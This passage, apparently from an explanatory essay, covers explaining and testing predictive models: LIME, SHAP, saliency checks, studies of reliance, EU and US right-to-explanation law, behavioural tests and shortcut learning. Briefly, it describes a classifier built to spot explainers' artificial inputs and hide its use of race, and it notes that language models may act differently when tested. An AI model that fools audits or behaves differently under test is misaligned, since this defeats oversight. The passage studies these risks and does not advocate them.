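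Experiments can show whether explanations improve decisions, but not whether a lender owes its applicants reasons, which is a moral and legal question. An explanation can also improve decisions without giving the people affected the reasons they are owed, or the reverse. For example, a highlighted patch on an X-ray may help a radiologist find a tumour, but it doesn't explain to a patient why she is at the bottom of a waiting list.

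### How LIME and SHAP explain one prediction

LIME and SHAP are the two best-known methods for explaining a single prediction. In their general form, both run the black-box model on altered versions of a case and compare the outputs, without using the model's internal workings.

LIME, which Marco Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, would explain a refused loan as follows:

1. Make up several thousand variants of the applicant by changing her features at random.
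2. Run the black box on each variant.
3. Fit a small linear model to the outputs, giving the most weight to the variants most like her.
4. Report the features with the largest weights in the linear model as the reasons.

In symbols, the third step looks for the simple model $g$ that minimises

$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z)\bigr)^2$$

Here $f(z)$ is the black box's output for variant $z$, and $\pi(z)$ is larger the closer $z$ is to the applicant.

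SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payment among people who earned it together. It starts from a reference case, such as a typical applicant, and switches the features one at a time to the real applicant's values. The contribution of feature $i$ is the change in the output when its turn comes, averaged over every possible order of the $k$ features:

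$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{k!}\sum_{\text{all orders}} \bigl(\text{output just after switching } i - \text{output just before}\bigr)$$

The contributions always add up to the difference between the applicant's prediction and the reference prediction. Ten features can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, so programs use shortcuts or a sample of the orders.

LIME and SHAP can disagree about the same case. Suppose a black box predicts a 40% risk of default for people who earn less than €25,000 and owe more than €10,000, and a 10% risk for everyone else. An applicant earns €24,000 and owes €30,000. In slightly altered versions of her application, a higher income often lowers the risk to 10%, while a smaller debt changes nothing, so LIME attributes the risk to her income. If SHAP's reference applicant earns €40,000 and owes nothing, SHAP splits the extra 30 points equally between income and debt,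 because whichever feature is changed last from the reference value to hers adds all 30. If the reference applicant earns €24,000 and owes nothing, SHAP attributes all 30 points to debt.

These results are all calculated correctly, but they answer different questions, so a lender that quotes one of them has chosen the question for the applicant. Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues found in 2022 that explanation methods often disagree in practice, and that data scientists who encounter these disagreements mostly have no principled way to choose between the methods.

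A dishonest lender could also exploit the made-up variants that LIME and SHAP use to explain a decision. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues built a classifier that used race to decide real cases but switched to a harmless feature whenever its input looked artificial. LIME and SHAP often ranked the harmless feature as the main reason for the classifier's decisions.

A more basic problem is that some saliency maps hardly depend on what the network has learned. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested several methods by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another. The maps from some methods changed, as they should, but those from others, such as guided backpropagation, barely did. Those maps mostly traced outlines in the picture, which a simple edge detector could have found. A doctor who saw the edge of a tumour highlighted would probably find the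 map convincing, even if the network had learned nothing about tumours.

### One bedroom and three bathrooms

A faithful explanation avoids these problems, but people may still not use it well. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* with a linear model, whose weights fully and correctly describe its calculation. They asked members of the public to estimate the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with the model's help.

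In the first experiment, 1,250 people saw one of four presentations of the model, or no model. The model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and people saw either its weights and predictions or only its predictions. Everyone with a model saw the same apartments and, with one exception, the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour had to come from the presentation. For each apartment, people guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price.

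People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions. But on ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature black box followed that model's. Following the two-feature model more closely would have helped them, because it was more accurate than they were.

The last apartment was invented and had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so the two surplus bathrooms raised its prediction by $700,000. People who could see this weight corrected the inflated price less than people who couldn't. On another unusual apartment, which was real and had one bedroom and two bathrooms, people with any version of the model did worse than people with none.

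Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran three more experiments to find out why:

- With 750 new people and prices cut to a tenth, closer to the national level, the results were much the same.
- Another 1,000 people estimated all the prices before hearing about the model, then revised their estimates. This time, those who saw the weights corrected the model's mistakes about as well as the others.
- For 800 more people, the researchers added a warning to some of the screens that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who saw the weights again corrected the model less. With it, they did about as well as those who saw a black box.

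The most likely explanation is that the weights drew people's attention away from the apartment. Someone reading a column of numbers may not notice that the apartment has more bathrooms than bedrooms. In the first two experiments, people made the worst estimates with the eight-feature model with visible weights, which put the most information on the screen.

The participants were online workers who earned between $1.00 and $2.50 for a task with nothing at stake, so doctors or loan officers might behave differently. The study also contains evidence that reading a model can help. To design the odd apartments, the researchers read the same weights that distracted users, saw that the model overvalued bathrooms, and invented a flat that would expose the fault. Similarly, in the pneumonia case, specialists found the asthma rule by studying a model before anyone used it. Reading a model seems to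 work better as a check before use than as an aid to each decision, where a plain warning about unusual cases did more good.

### Explanations that people can check

Later research has found mixed results on whether explanations improve decisions. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people and AI together did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself, and adding an explanation made no significant difference. In medicine, the review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found 13 studies that measured the effect of explanations on performance. Performance improved in five, did not change in six and got worse in two. This count gives small studies, which could easily miss a benefit, the same weight as large ones, but it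 does show that explanations don't reliably help.

Explanations have sometimes helped people a great deal. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) gave experts in real jobs either a black box's predictions alone or the same kind of predictions with heatmaps. In the manufacturing task, the experts' median error rate with heatmaps was a fifth of the rate with predictions alone.

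A heatmap on a product shows an inspector where to look, and she can then see for herself whether there is a scratch. This result fits the general account in *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) that an explanation can improve a decision only if it contains information the person lacks. The paper's reanalysis of two earlier studies supports this account. All three kinds of explanation improved people's performance at spotting deceptive texts, which is hard for them. Their performance improved little when they judged whether a text was positive or negative, and there the explanations added almost nothing to what they could already see.

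An explanation can be useful even when the prediction is wrong. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, members of the public interpreted radiology reports. In some cases the reader and the AI both gave the wrong answer, but the reader switched to the right one after seeing the AI's explanation, presumably because it led them to reconsider the evidence.

More often, explanations seem to make people agree with the AI. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) measured "appropriate reliance", or how often people followed correct advice or overrode incorrect advice. Plain-language explanations raised it by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

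An invented example shows how a total can rise although nobody has become better at spotting mistakes. Suppose explanations make people 5 percentage points more likely to accept any advice, right or wrong. The results for 100 cases depend on how accurate the AI is:

| | Right decisions without explanations | Right decisions with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| AI right in 80 cases | 68 + 8 = 76 | 72 + 7 = 79 |
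| AI right in 50 cases | 42.5 + 20 = 62.5 | 45 + 17.5 = 62.5 |

The first number in each sum is how often people followed correct advice, and the second is how often they overrode wrong advice. Accepting more advice leads to more correct decisions with the better AI but not with the worse one. But a hospital using the better AI could get the same gain by telling its doctors to trust it more.

Explanations written by language models may make this worse, because they are fluent whether or not the prediction is right. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people who read them relied on the AI more than people who saw only its predictions. Much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong, and participants' overall accuracy hardly changed. The analysis was exploratory and needs repeating, but the result is consistent with the other experiments.

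People's reports about an explanation are a poor guide to its value. In the first apartment experiment, participants who saw the two-feature model's weights expressed slightly more confidence in the model than those who saw the eight-feature black box, but they didn't follow it more closely. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) recommends measuring people's performance and recovery from errors as well as their trust, and finds that the best kind of support varies with the task. Its first study reveals the AI's prediction and explanation at separate stages, so that benefits from the prediction alone aren't attributed to the explanation.

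### The case against requiring explanations in medicine

In 2021, before most of these experiments, Babic, Gerke and colleagues argued in the journal *Science* that regulators should not make explanations a condition for selling medical AI. Their article, *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, covers only post-hoc explanations. They share Rudin's doubts about fidelity, but their conclusion is closer to London's.

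They describe the benefit of such explanations as "ersatz understanding". A doctor who reads a simple account of a black box feels she understands it, but the account may have little to do with how the black box reached its prediction. Changing a few pixels in a scan can also produce a very different explanation, and even an expert may be unable to say why.

Babic and colleagues also doubt that explanations help establish who is responsible for a mistake. After a patient is harmed, investigators need to know what the system actually did, and an approximation could mislead them. Many products combine several black boxes, so investigators would have to piece together several approximations.

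A legal requirement would also limit developers to selling models that a simple method can approximate well, which might exclude the most accurate ones for medical images and genetic data. Babic and colleagues would instead have regulators ask for clinical trials, at least for riskier devices, and test how a system performs with its intended users. At the time, developers had brought most medical AI devices to the US market by showing that the devices were substantially equivalent to a product already on sale, usually without a trial.

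The experiments support their main point, since requiring every system to come with an explanation would sometimes make decisions worse. But they go too far in suggesting that explanations are unlikely to help. A heatmap that misdescribes a network's calculation can still help an inspector if it points to a scratch she can see. The trials they recommend could identify the systems for which such explanations help.

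They also suggest letting doctors and patients change the inputs and see how the output changes. This is also a kind of explanation, and it is more reliable than a fitted approximation because the outputs come from the black box itself.

Babic and colleagues make one exception, for cases such as a hospital that has too few dialysis machines and uses a model's predictions of kidney damage to decide who gets one. They think the hospital should use an interpretable model from the outset, even a less accurate one, so that everyone can know in advance how the hospital will decide. Their reason is fairness to the patients competing for the machines, which an explanation produced after the decision would not provide.

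### A ten-euro phone contract

European law already gives people a right to some explanations. The leading case began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated assessment of her creditworthiness by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) reports that she was refused even though her credit score was good.

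The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not provided it, and another asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the firm had to do. The Court's answer, in case C-203/22, came on 27 February 2025. Its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (CJEU, 2025), contains three points that bear on how transparent a model has to be:

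- The firm must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how.
- Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because it would not be a concise and intelligible explanation. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result could be appropriate.
- If the firm believes that the information includes trade secrets, it must show them to a court or regulator, which decides how much the customer may see. National law can't simply exclude trade secrets from her right.

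The ruling therefore doesn't require lenders to use a white box, though publishing a black box would not satisfy it. A lender with a short rule list could probably comply by sending the customer the list and marking the rule that applied to her. A lender with a neural network can also comply, but it has to find out how the network used her data, because a plausible explanation about people like her would not describe the principles "actually applied".

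### When the AI Act's right applies

The GDPR right in that case concerns automated decisions. *Article 86* of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, also covers decisions that people make based on an AI system's output. It applies to most uses that the Act lists as high-risk. The decision must have legal or similarly serious effects, and the person affected must believe that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the organisation that used the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article does not apply where other EU law already gives her this right.

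*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from BEUC, the European consumer organisation that campaigned for the article, says that these explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. That is a stricter standard than making people feel informed, and the experiments show that an explanation can make people feel informed without enabling them to challenge a decision effectively.

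It is not entirely clear when people can start using the right. The AI Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, and Article 86 is not among the parts that the EU later postponed, so it formally applies now. But in July 2026 the EU adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which delayed the rules for classifying and regulating the listed high-risk systems until 2 December 2027. The National Law Review notes that credit assessment is among the affected uses. A lender could argue that until December 2027 none of its systems legally counts as high-risk, so nobody can invoke Article 86 against it. The amended starting dates, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, do not settle whether that argument is correct.

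Under the same regulation, the Act covers high-risk systems that were on the market before the new date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A bank that keeps an old scoring model unchanged might therefore never owe an explanation under Article 86, though the GDPR would still apply to its automated decisions. Older high-risk systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030.

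### Specific and accurate reasons

American law takes a narrower approach to credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to give reasons when they turn someone down. *Circular 2023-03* (2023), from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), quotes the main conditions: the reasons must be specific, be the principal ones, and "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".

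The CFPB interpreted "specific" strictly. According to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Mandates Additional Specificity in Adverse Action Communications* (2023), a lender that cut a customer's credit limit because of where she shopped would have to give details such as the type of shop or the goods she had bought, rather than just cite her "purchasing history".

The CFPB's earlier *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022–03* (2022) said that lenders must meet these conditions even if their algorithms are too complex for them to identify the reasons. A lender that could not find out why its model had refused someone could not lawfully use it for that purpose. The CFPB withdrew the circular, and with it this official interpretation, on 12 May 2025. The withdrawal did not change the duty to give specific and accurate reasons, which comes from the Act and Regulation B.

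### Reasons for one refused loan

An invented case shows how a lender can meet such requirements without disclosing its model, and how it can fail. A lender's black box estimates each applicant's risk of default, and the lender refuses anyone above 10%. One applicant earns €30,000, owes €18,000, has €10,000 in savings and missed a payment in the past year. The model puts her risk at 14%. The lender then runs the model again with some of her details changed:

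| Change to her details | Estimated risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | Refuse |
| No missed payment | 9% | Approve |
| Income of €60,000 | 11% | Refuse |
| Debts of €9,000 | 9.5% | Approve |
| Debts of €9,000 and savings of €1,000 | 12% | Refuse |
| A different postcode | 8% | Approve |

The lender can truthfully write to her: "You missed a payment in the past year. If you had not, and everything else had been the same, we would have approved your loan." The letter describes how the real model treats her case, without approximation, so the problem of fidelity doesn't arise. It also reveals almost nothing that a competitor could copy.

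Other letters would be false or misleading. Suppose the post-hoc rule "the lender refuses people on low incomes" matches 90% of the lender's decisions. A letter telling this applicant that she was refused because of her low income would still be wrong, because the model would have refused her even if she earned twice as much.

Advice can be false even when the model's output is correct. Suppose a lender tells a rejected applicant, "Pay off €9,000 of your debts and you will qualify." If she pays with her savings, she will be refused again, because the advice holds only if her savings stay the same. In practice, changing one figure often changes others. The lender may also have replaced the model by the time she reapplies.

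The letter about the missed payment is true but incomplete, because moving her to a different postcode lowers the estimate more than removing the missed payment does. American law requires a notice to give the principal reasons, and one that leaves out the postcode would hardly do that. If the postcode stands in for ethnicity, it is also the fact she would most need to challenge the decision.

She can't tell from the letter which results the lender left out, but a regulator with access to the model could look for them. If the model has 50 features and the regulator tries 20 values of each, changing one feature at a time takes 1,000 runs. Changing every pair of features takes another 490,000, which is still manageable for a model that scores thousands of applicants a second.

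## How to test whether a predictive model behaves sensibly

A regulator can test a lender's model without tracing its calculation by rerunning it on altered applications. The grey-box position depends on such external checks for every part of a model that people can't read. The usual check is accuracy on held-out cases, but a single average can hide many faults. More specific tests change an input in a known way and compare the change in the output with the change expected from a sensible model.

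### Writing down what is sensible

Testers need to decide what they expect before they see any results, because people can invent a reason for almost any pattern afterwards. A lender's list might look like this, with each change made on its own:

- The estimated risk of default should stay the same if the applicant's name or application number changes.
- It should fall or stay the same if income or savings rise.
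- It should rise or stay the same if debts grow or the applicant has missed another payment.
- The lender has no firm expectation about age, so it doesn't test the direction of that effect.

Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025), in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, got such a list from doctors. Their model used boosted trees to predict which prostate cancer patients would survive for ten years after treatment, based on the records of 85,432 people. They asked five clinicians how an increase in each feature would affect survival if nothing else changed. When most of the five agreed on a direction, the team discussed the feature further with a clinical colleague. Nine of the 23 features ended up with an expected direction, including age, tumour stage and the blood level of the protein PSA. A higher value of any of the nine should never improve a patient's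 predicted chance of survival.

Five opinions are a small sample, and doctors can all make the same mistake, as surgeons did about mastectomy. A failed test may therefore mean that the expectation was wrong rather than the model. But other experts can challenge a written list of expectations much more easily than one doctor's feeling that a model looks reasonable.

### Three kinds of test

CheckList, a method for testing language software, adapts an idea from software engineering: test each ability separately, using only inputs and outputs. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, defined three kinds of test, which also work for a lender:

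| Kind of test | Example for text | Example for loans |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality: a simple case with a known answer | "The food is not poor" is not a negative comment | An applicant with a high income, no debts and no missed payments is a low risk |
| Invariance: a change that should make no difference | Replacing one city with another in a tweet about an airline | Changing the application number |
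| Directional expectation: a change that should move the output one way, if at all | Adding "You are lame" should not make a tweet more positive | Adding a missed payment should not lower the risk |

Ribeiro and colleagues tried the method on commercial services that classify text as positive, negative or neutral. In late 2019, Google's service changed its answer for 20.8% of tweets when the researchers swapped the place name, and rated 34.6% of tweets as clearly more positive after they added an insult. The services of Google, Microsoft and Amazon all failed at least 90% of the time on sentences such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't."

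An ordinary accuracy score shows little of this. Two research models scored 92.7% and 94.8% on a standard benchmark, but the first failed on 84.8% of the sentences about the plane and the second on 7.2%. These failure rates show that a fault exists but not how often users would meet it, because the researchers produced the sentences from templates, and real customers may seldom write that way.

CheckList also helped a team responsible for a commercial model find new bugs in it, although they had already tested it extensively. In another study, people who used CheckList found almost three times as many bugs as people who didn't. *Test It Before You Trust It* (Racharak, 2025) applies this kind of software testing to language models that learn a task from examples in their prompt.

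Invariance and directional tests are especially useful to lenders because they don't require knowing the actual outcome of any case. A lender has to wait years to find out whether a borrower repays, and it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. But it can check immediately whether adding a missed payment to anyone's record lowers the model's estimate of their risk.

### Curves of average response

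A directional test counts failures, while a response curve shows where in a feature's range they occur. The most common kind is the partial dependence plot. To draw one for income, an analyst sets everybody's income to €20,000, runs the model on all of them and averages the outputs, then repeats this at €21,000 and so on. The height of the curve at value $v$ is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(v, \text{other features of person } i)$$

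where $f$ is the model's output and $n$ is the number of people.

When Vallon and colleagues plotted these curves for their model, predicted survival went up and down as tumour stage and PSA rose, although it should only have gone down. This happened even in ranges with many patients, so a shortage of data was not the only cause.

An average can also hide opposite effects. If a longer loan raises the risk by five points for half the applicants and lowers it by five for the other half, the average curve is flat. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (2013) therefore proposed drawing a separate curve for each case.

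Correlated features cause a different problem. *TWICE* (2026), a study of wages, gives the example of age and time in a job. Drawing a curve for time in the job involves setting everyone's value to 25 years at some point, even for people who are 22. The training data contains no such people, so the model's output for them could be almost anything. Suppose a credit model estimates a 40% risk of default for these impossible applicants, who make up 30% of the total, and 5% for everyone else. The average is then 15.5%, although the estimate for real applicants with 25 years in a job is only 5%. If the average at five years is 8%, the curve wrongly suggests that long service makes people riskier.

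Averaging only the people who really have 25 years in a job would avoid the impossible cases. But these people are also older, so the curve would mix the effect of age with that of long service. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, introduced accumulated local effects to avoid both problems:

1. Divide the feature's range into short intervals, such as 24 to 26 years in a job.
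2. Take only the people who fall in an interval. Run the model with each person's value moved to the top of the interval, then to the bottom, and average the differences.
3. Add up these average differences from one interval to the next.

No employee's value changes by more than two years, so the altered cases stay close to real ones. Each employee is compared only with herself, so age differences between short-serving and long-serving employees don't distort the result. These curves are still averages and can hide opposite effects. They are also estimates, and *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation* (2026) separates the errors in both kinds of curve into those from the model and those from drawing the curve with limited data.

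### Intensive care patients

In *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions* (2025), Pias, Afrose and colleagues tested models that use 48 hours of measurements to predict whether an intensive care patient will die in hospital. They took the records of five real patients who had healthy readings and survived, moved one or more vital signs into a dangerous range, and checked whether the predicted risk rose above the level that would trigger an alert.

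When a single vital sign was dangerous, two of the three main models detected the danger in only about 38% of cases, and the third in 22%. The third, a neural network that first processes each vital sign separately, gave patients with very rapid breathing an average risk of 5%, below the 22% needed for an alert. The models also missed 66% of injuries in the altered records.

The clearest failure involved a scale that doctors use to measure consciousness. The same network predicted a 1% risk of death for a patient with the worst possible movement score. When the researchers raised that score from 1 to 3 and left the other scores unchanged, the predicted risk rose to 58%. This change is in the wrong direction, which is clear even without knowing the patient's true risk.

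Some of the other results are easier to dispute. A real patient who breathed far too slowly for two days would probably have other abnormal readings too, so a record with only one dangerous value may be unrealistic. Doctors reviewed only 18 of the 177,507 altered records, and the researchers labelled the rest using published ranges for healthy readings. But the models also missed cases in which six vital signs were dangerous at once. The best of the three models recognised 69% of these cases, and the worst, a logistic regression, only 6%.

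An ordinary test would probably have missed these faults, because few held-out patients have extreme readings. Pias and colleagues also looked inside one network and found that most of its neurons hardly reacted to changes in blood sugar. This supported their earlier finding that the predicted risk hardly changed with blood sugar.

### Building an expectation into the model

A modeller who finds a curve going the wrong way can often correct it with a monotonicity constraint, which guarantees that the output never falls, or never rises, as a chosen feature increases. For example, if predicted risk must not rise with income, the algorithm for boosted trees rejects any split on income that would give higher earners a higher risk, and it limits later splits so that they can't reverse the order. The final model is a sum of trees that each satisfy the constraint, so it satisfies the constraint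 too.

Vallon and colleagues retrained their prostate cancer model with constraints on the nine features. The erratic curves disappeared, and the AUC stayed at 0.77. They also compared the constrained and unconstrained models on training sets of different sizes, drawing 300 random sets of each size. With only 100 or 200 patients, the constrained models predicted better, presumably because the doctors' knowledge made up for the lack of data. With more patients, the two did equally well.

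The team also tested whether clinicians could recognise the better model from how it handled individual patients. Six clinicians compared SHAP charts from both models for 216 patients. They saw the difference more easily when the two charts differed more, so a check that relies on clinicians noticing faults, unlike a written rule, could easily miss small ones.

A constraint can be harmful if the expectation behind it is wrong. Very low and very high blood pressure are both dangerous, so a model required to predict that risk always rises with blood pressure would miss the danger of low pressure. The logistic regression in the intensive care study had this weakness because it responded to at most one end of each vital sign's range. In lending, *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (2025) notes that nobody had systematically measured how much accuracy a model loses when a constraint is in the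 wrong direction.

### Thirty-seven violations

An invented example puts these methods together. A lender refuses anyone whose estimated risk of default is above 10%. It takes 1,000 recent applications, raises the income in each by €5,000, leaves everything else alone and runs its model again. The estimated risk falls or stays the same for 963 applicants and rises for 37. A curve of average response would slope downwards and reveal nothing unusual. The lender therefore examines the 37 individually:

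| Applicants | What happened | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | The risk rose by less than 0.1 points and no decision changed | The model's output is slightly jagged |
| 9 | The applicants are apprentices, and the rise took their pay above that of any apprentice in the training data | The altered applications are unrealistic |
| 4 | The risk rose from just under 10% to between 11% and 13% | The lender would refuse these people for earning more |

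The last four matter most. If the lender receives 50,000 applications a year, about 200 of those applicants would be in the same position, though an estimate based on four cases is very rough. These four were not harmed, because the lender approved them at their real incomes. To find people who were harmed, the lender must reverse the test by lowering the incomes of those it refused and looking for anyone it would then have approved.

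The lender retrains the model with a constraint on income. Suppose the AUC on held-out loans falls from 0.781 to 0.779. The lender adopts the new model because the loss is small and it will never have to tell an applicant that a lower salary would have got her the loan. The lender also repeats all its other tests, since retraining may have changed how the model uses debts or savings.

If the constraint had reduced accuracy by much more, the lender could have kept the old model and added a check to every refusal. The computer would rerun the application with several lower incomes, and if any of them led to approval, a member of staff would decide the case. This would protect applicants from one known fault, but it would not explain why the model has it.

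### What 3,000 clean tests allow

Suppose the new model passes every test. If it fails in a fraction $p$ of the cases it meets in use, the chance that $n$ independent tests drawn from those cases reveal no failure is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate that is compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence is the solution of

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

For 3,000 tests, the upper limit $p$ on the failure rate is almost exactly 0.1%. A lender that finds no failures in 3,000 tests therefore can't rule out a failure rate of about 1,000 per million applications, though the true rate may be far lower or even zero. The limit is inversely proportional to the number of tests, so ruling out a rate above one in a million would take about three million tests.

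A random sample of applicants can miss failures that affect only a small group. If the model fails for everyone who works at sea, and they make up 0.1% of applicants, there is a 5% chance that a random sample of 3,000 includes none of them. A group that makes up 0.5% of applicants would contribute only about 15 tests, and if the model passes all 15, its failure rate for that group could still be as high as 18%.

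The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent, come from the cases the model will be used on, and detect any failure that occurs. The intensive care records meet neither of the first two conditions, because the researchers made nearly all 177,507 of them by altering the records of five patients. The formula therefore would not have applied even if the models had passed every test. The failures were still informative, because a single failure shows that a fault exists. The formula also assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use, which may not be true of language models.

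### Equal scores, different behaviour

A training process is underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on held-out cases, so a good test score may not determine which model a developer ends up with. Underspecification is closely related to the Rashomon set, but *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) examines how such models behave on unfamiliar data.

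One study trained ten copies of a neural network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs, varying only the random numbers used to start the last stage of training. The copies' AUCs varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set, and the smaller number of photographs did not easily explain the difference. Two of the copies showed nearly the same relation between estimated risk and actual disease on four familiar types of camera, but clearly different relations on the new one.

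The effect was much larger in a test of 50 copies of a network that recognises everyday objects. Their accuracy on ordinary pictures had a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, compared with 2.4 points on heavily pixelated ones. A copy's accuracy on ordinary pictures was a poor predictor of its accuracy on pixelated ones.

Copies of a model can also differ in their social biases. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 language models to work out whom a pronoun refers to, and each was right 96.0% to 96.5% of the time. They then measured the correlation between each model's choice of "he" or "she" for a job and the actual share of women in that job. It was 0.26 for one model and 0.51 for another.

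In the example of the closed factory, any accurate model would probably have learned to rely on the postcode. With underspecification, some copies have the fault and others don't, and the ordinary test doesn't show which. A hospital therefore needs to test the particular copy it will use, and test again whenever the supplier retrains it. The supplier could train ten copies and keep the one that does best with the new camera. But it would need a fresh set of photographs to measure how good that copy is, because it chose the copy for doing well on the first set.

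### Testing at a new hospital

A random split of one hospital's records can't show how well a model works at another hospital, where the cameras, doctors and habits differ. *Treatment Recommendations for Clinical Deterioration on the Wards* describes models trained on patients from three American health systems and tested on patients from a fourth. In *Early Machine Learning-Based Identification of Hospitalized Patients at Low Risk*, Gyimah, Pudasaini and colleagues (2026) tested their previously published model for pneumonia patients on records from a Boston hospital.

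Gyimah and colleagues tested the model without first recalibrating it, that is, without adjusting its risk estimates to fit the Boston patients. Recalibration requires local patients with known outcomes. Testing without it shows how well the model works at a hospital that simply installs it, rather than how well it could work at one that recalibrates it first.

Testing a model on thousands of patients from one new hospital provides evidence about only that hospital. The formula for clean results also applies if each hospital counts as one test. If a model works at three randomly chosen hospitals, it could still fail at up to 63% of the others, at 95% confidence. To bring that limit below 10%, it would have to work at all of 29 randomly chosen hospitals. Few developers could arrange this, so a hospital is better off testing the model on its own recent patients before using it.

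Testing at a new site also can't reveal a fault that all sites share. D'Amour and colleagues mention a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied heavily on the ink marks that doctors draw around suspicious spots. If doctors at the new clinic draw the same marks, the network will do well, but it will fail when patients photograph their own skin before a doctor has marked it.

### Right answers for bad reasons

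Comparing similar patients can reveal when a model relies on a shortcut. In *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images*, Dawood, Branson and colleagues (2026) studied models that predict a tumour's genetic features, such as a mutation in the BRAF gene, from microscope images. These mutations often occur together with other features that affect how the tissue looks, so a model can do well by detecting those features instead of the mutation.

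Suppose 200 of 1,000 tumours have a visible feature, and 160 of those 200 also have the mutation a model is meant to predict. Of the other 800, only 40 have the mutation. A model that detects only the visible feature classifies 920 tumours correctly, or 92%. But it gives the same answer for every tumour with the feature, and the same answer for every tumour without it, so it can't help a doctor who already knows whether her patient's tumour has the feature.

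Dawood and colleagues analysed more than 8,000 patient samples from four types of cancer. When they tested the models within groups of similar tumours, accuracy fell substantially, according to the University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk "shortcut learning" rather than detecting true biology*. For some predictions, the models scored just over 80%, while the tumour's grade alone, which pathologists already record, scored about 75%. The researchers conclude that such models can't yet replace molecular tests, though they may help decide which patients to test first. They reached this conclusion without explaining how any model made its predictions, but they had to know which other features to compare.

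*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known case of a shortcut. It compares two image classifiers that both recognised horses very accurately, tracing each one's score back through its calculation to the pixels that contributed most. For a deep neural network, these pixels were on the horse and its rider, but for an older type of classifier they were in the bottom left corner, where a tag named the photograph's source.

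About a fifth of the horse pictures in the collection had such a tag, and pictures of other things did not. Nobody had noticed this among the 9,963 images. The test pictures came from the same collection, so the shortcut worked on them too. The researchers confirmed the explanation by editing pictures. When they cut the tag out of horse pictures, the older classifier's confidence dropped sharply, while the neural network's hardly changed. When they pasted a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the older classifier labelled it a horse.

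The neural network also used a shortcut, recognising some aeroplanes by the strips that software had added to make the pictures square. These strips were usually plain blue because the planes were in the sky. Changing how the software filled them in strongly affected the network's answers. People had missed the shortcut when they examined the network's heatmaps one at a time, and the researchers found it by having a computer sort the heatmaps into groups.

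The paper takes its title from Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) recounts that Hans convinced a commission of experts. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then had people ask Hans questions whose answers they did not know, and Hans failed, because he had been responding to small changes in the questioner's posture. Pfungst could test this without examining the horse's internal workings, but he first had to suspect that the questioner was influencing the answers.

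A similar outside test, covering one small patch of each picture at a time and rerunning the classifier, would probably have exposed the classifier's reliance on the tag. Doctors could also have discovered the asthma rule in an unreadable pneumonia model by switching asthma on and off in patients' records. In these cases, looking inside the model quickly showed what to test, but the outside test was still needed to confirm the answer because some heatmaps barely depend on what a network has learned.

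Outside tests are much less likely to find a rule that applies only to a rare combination of features. In the example of the refused loan, changing every pair of the model's 50 features took 490,000 runs. Changing every set of five would take almost seven trillion runs, or more than 20 years at 10,000 runs a second. A GAM limited to pairs of features can't contain a rule that depends on five features acting together, so anyone who knows the model's form can rule out such a rule without testing.

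## How to judge a language model that may know it is being tested

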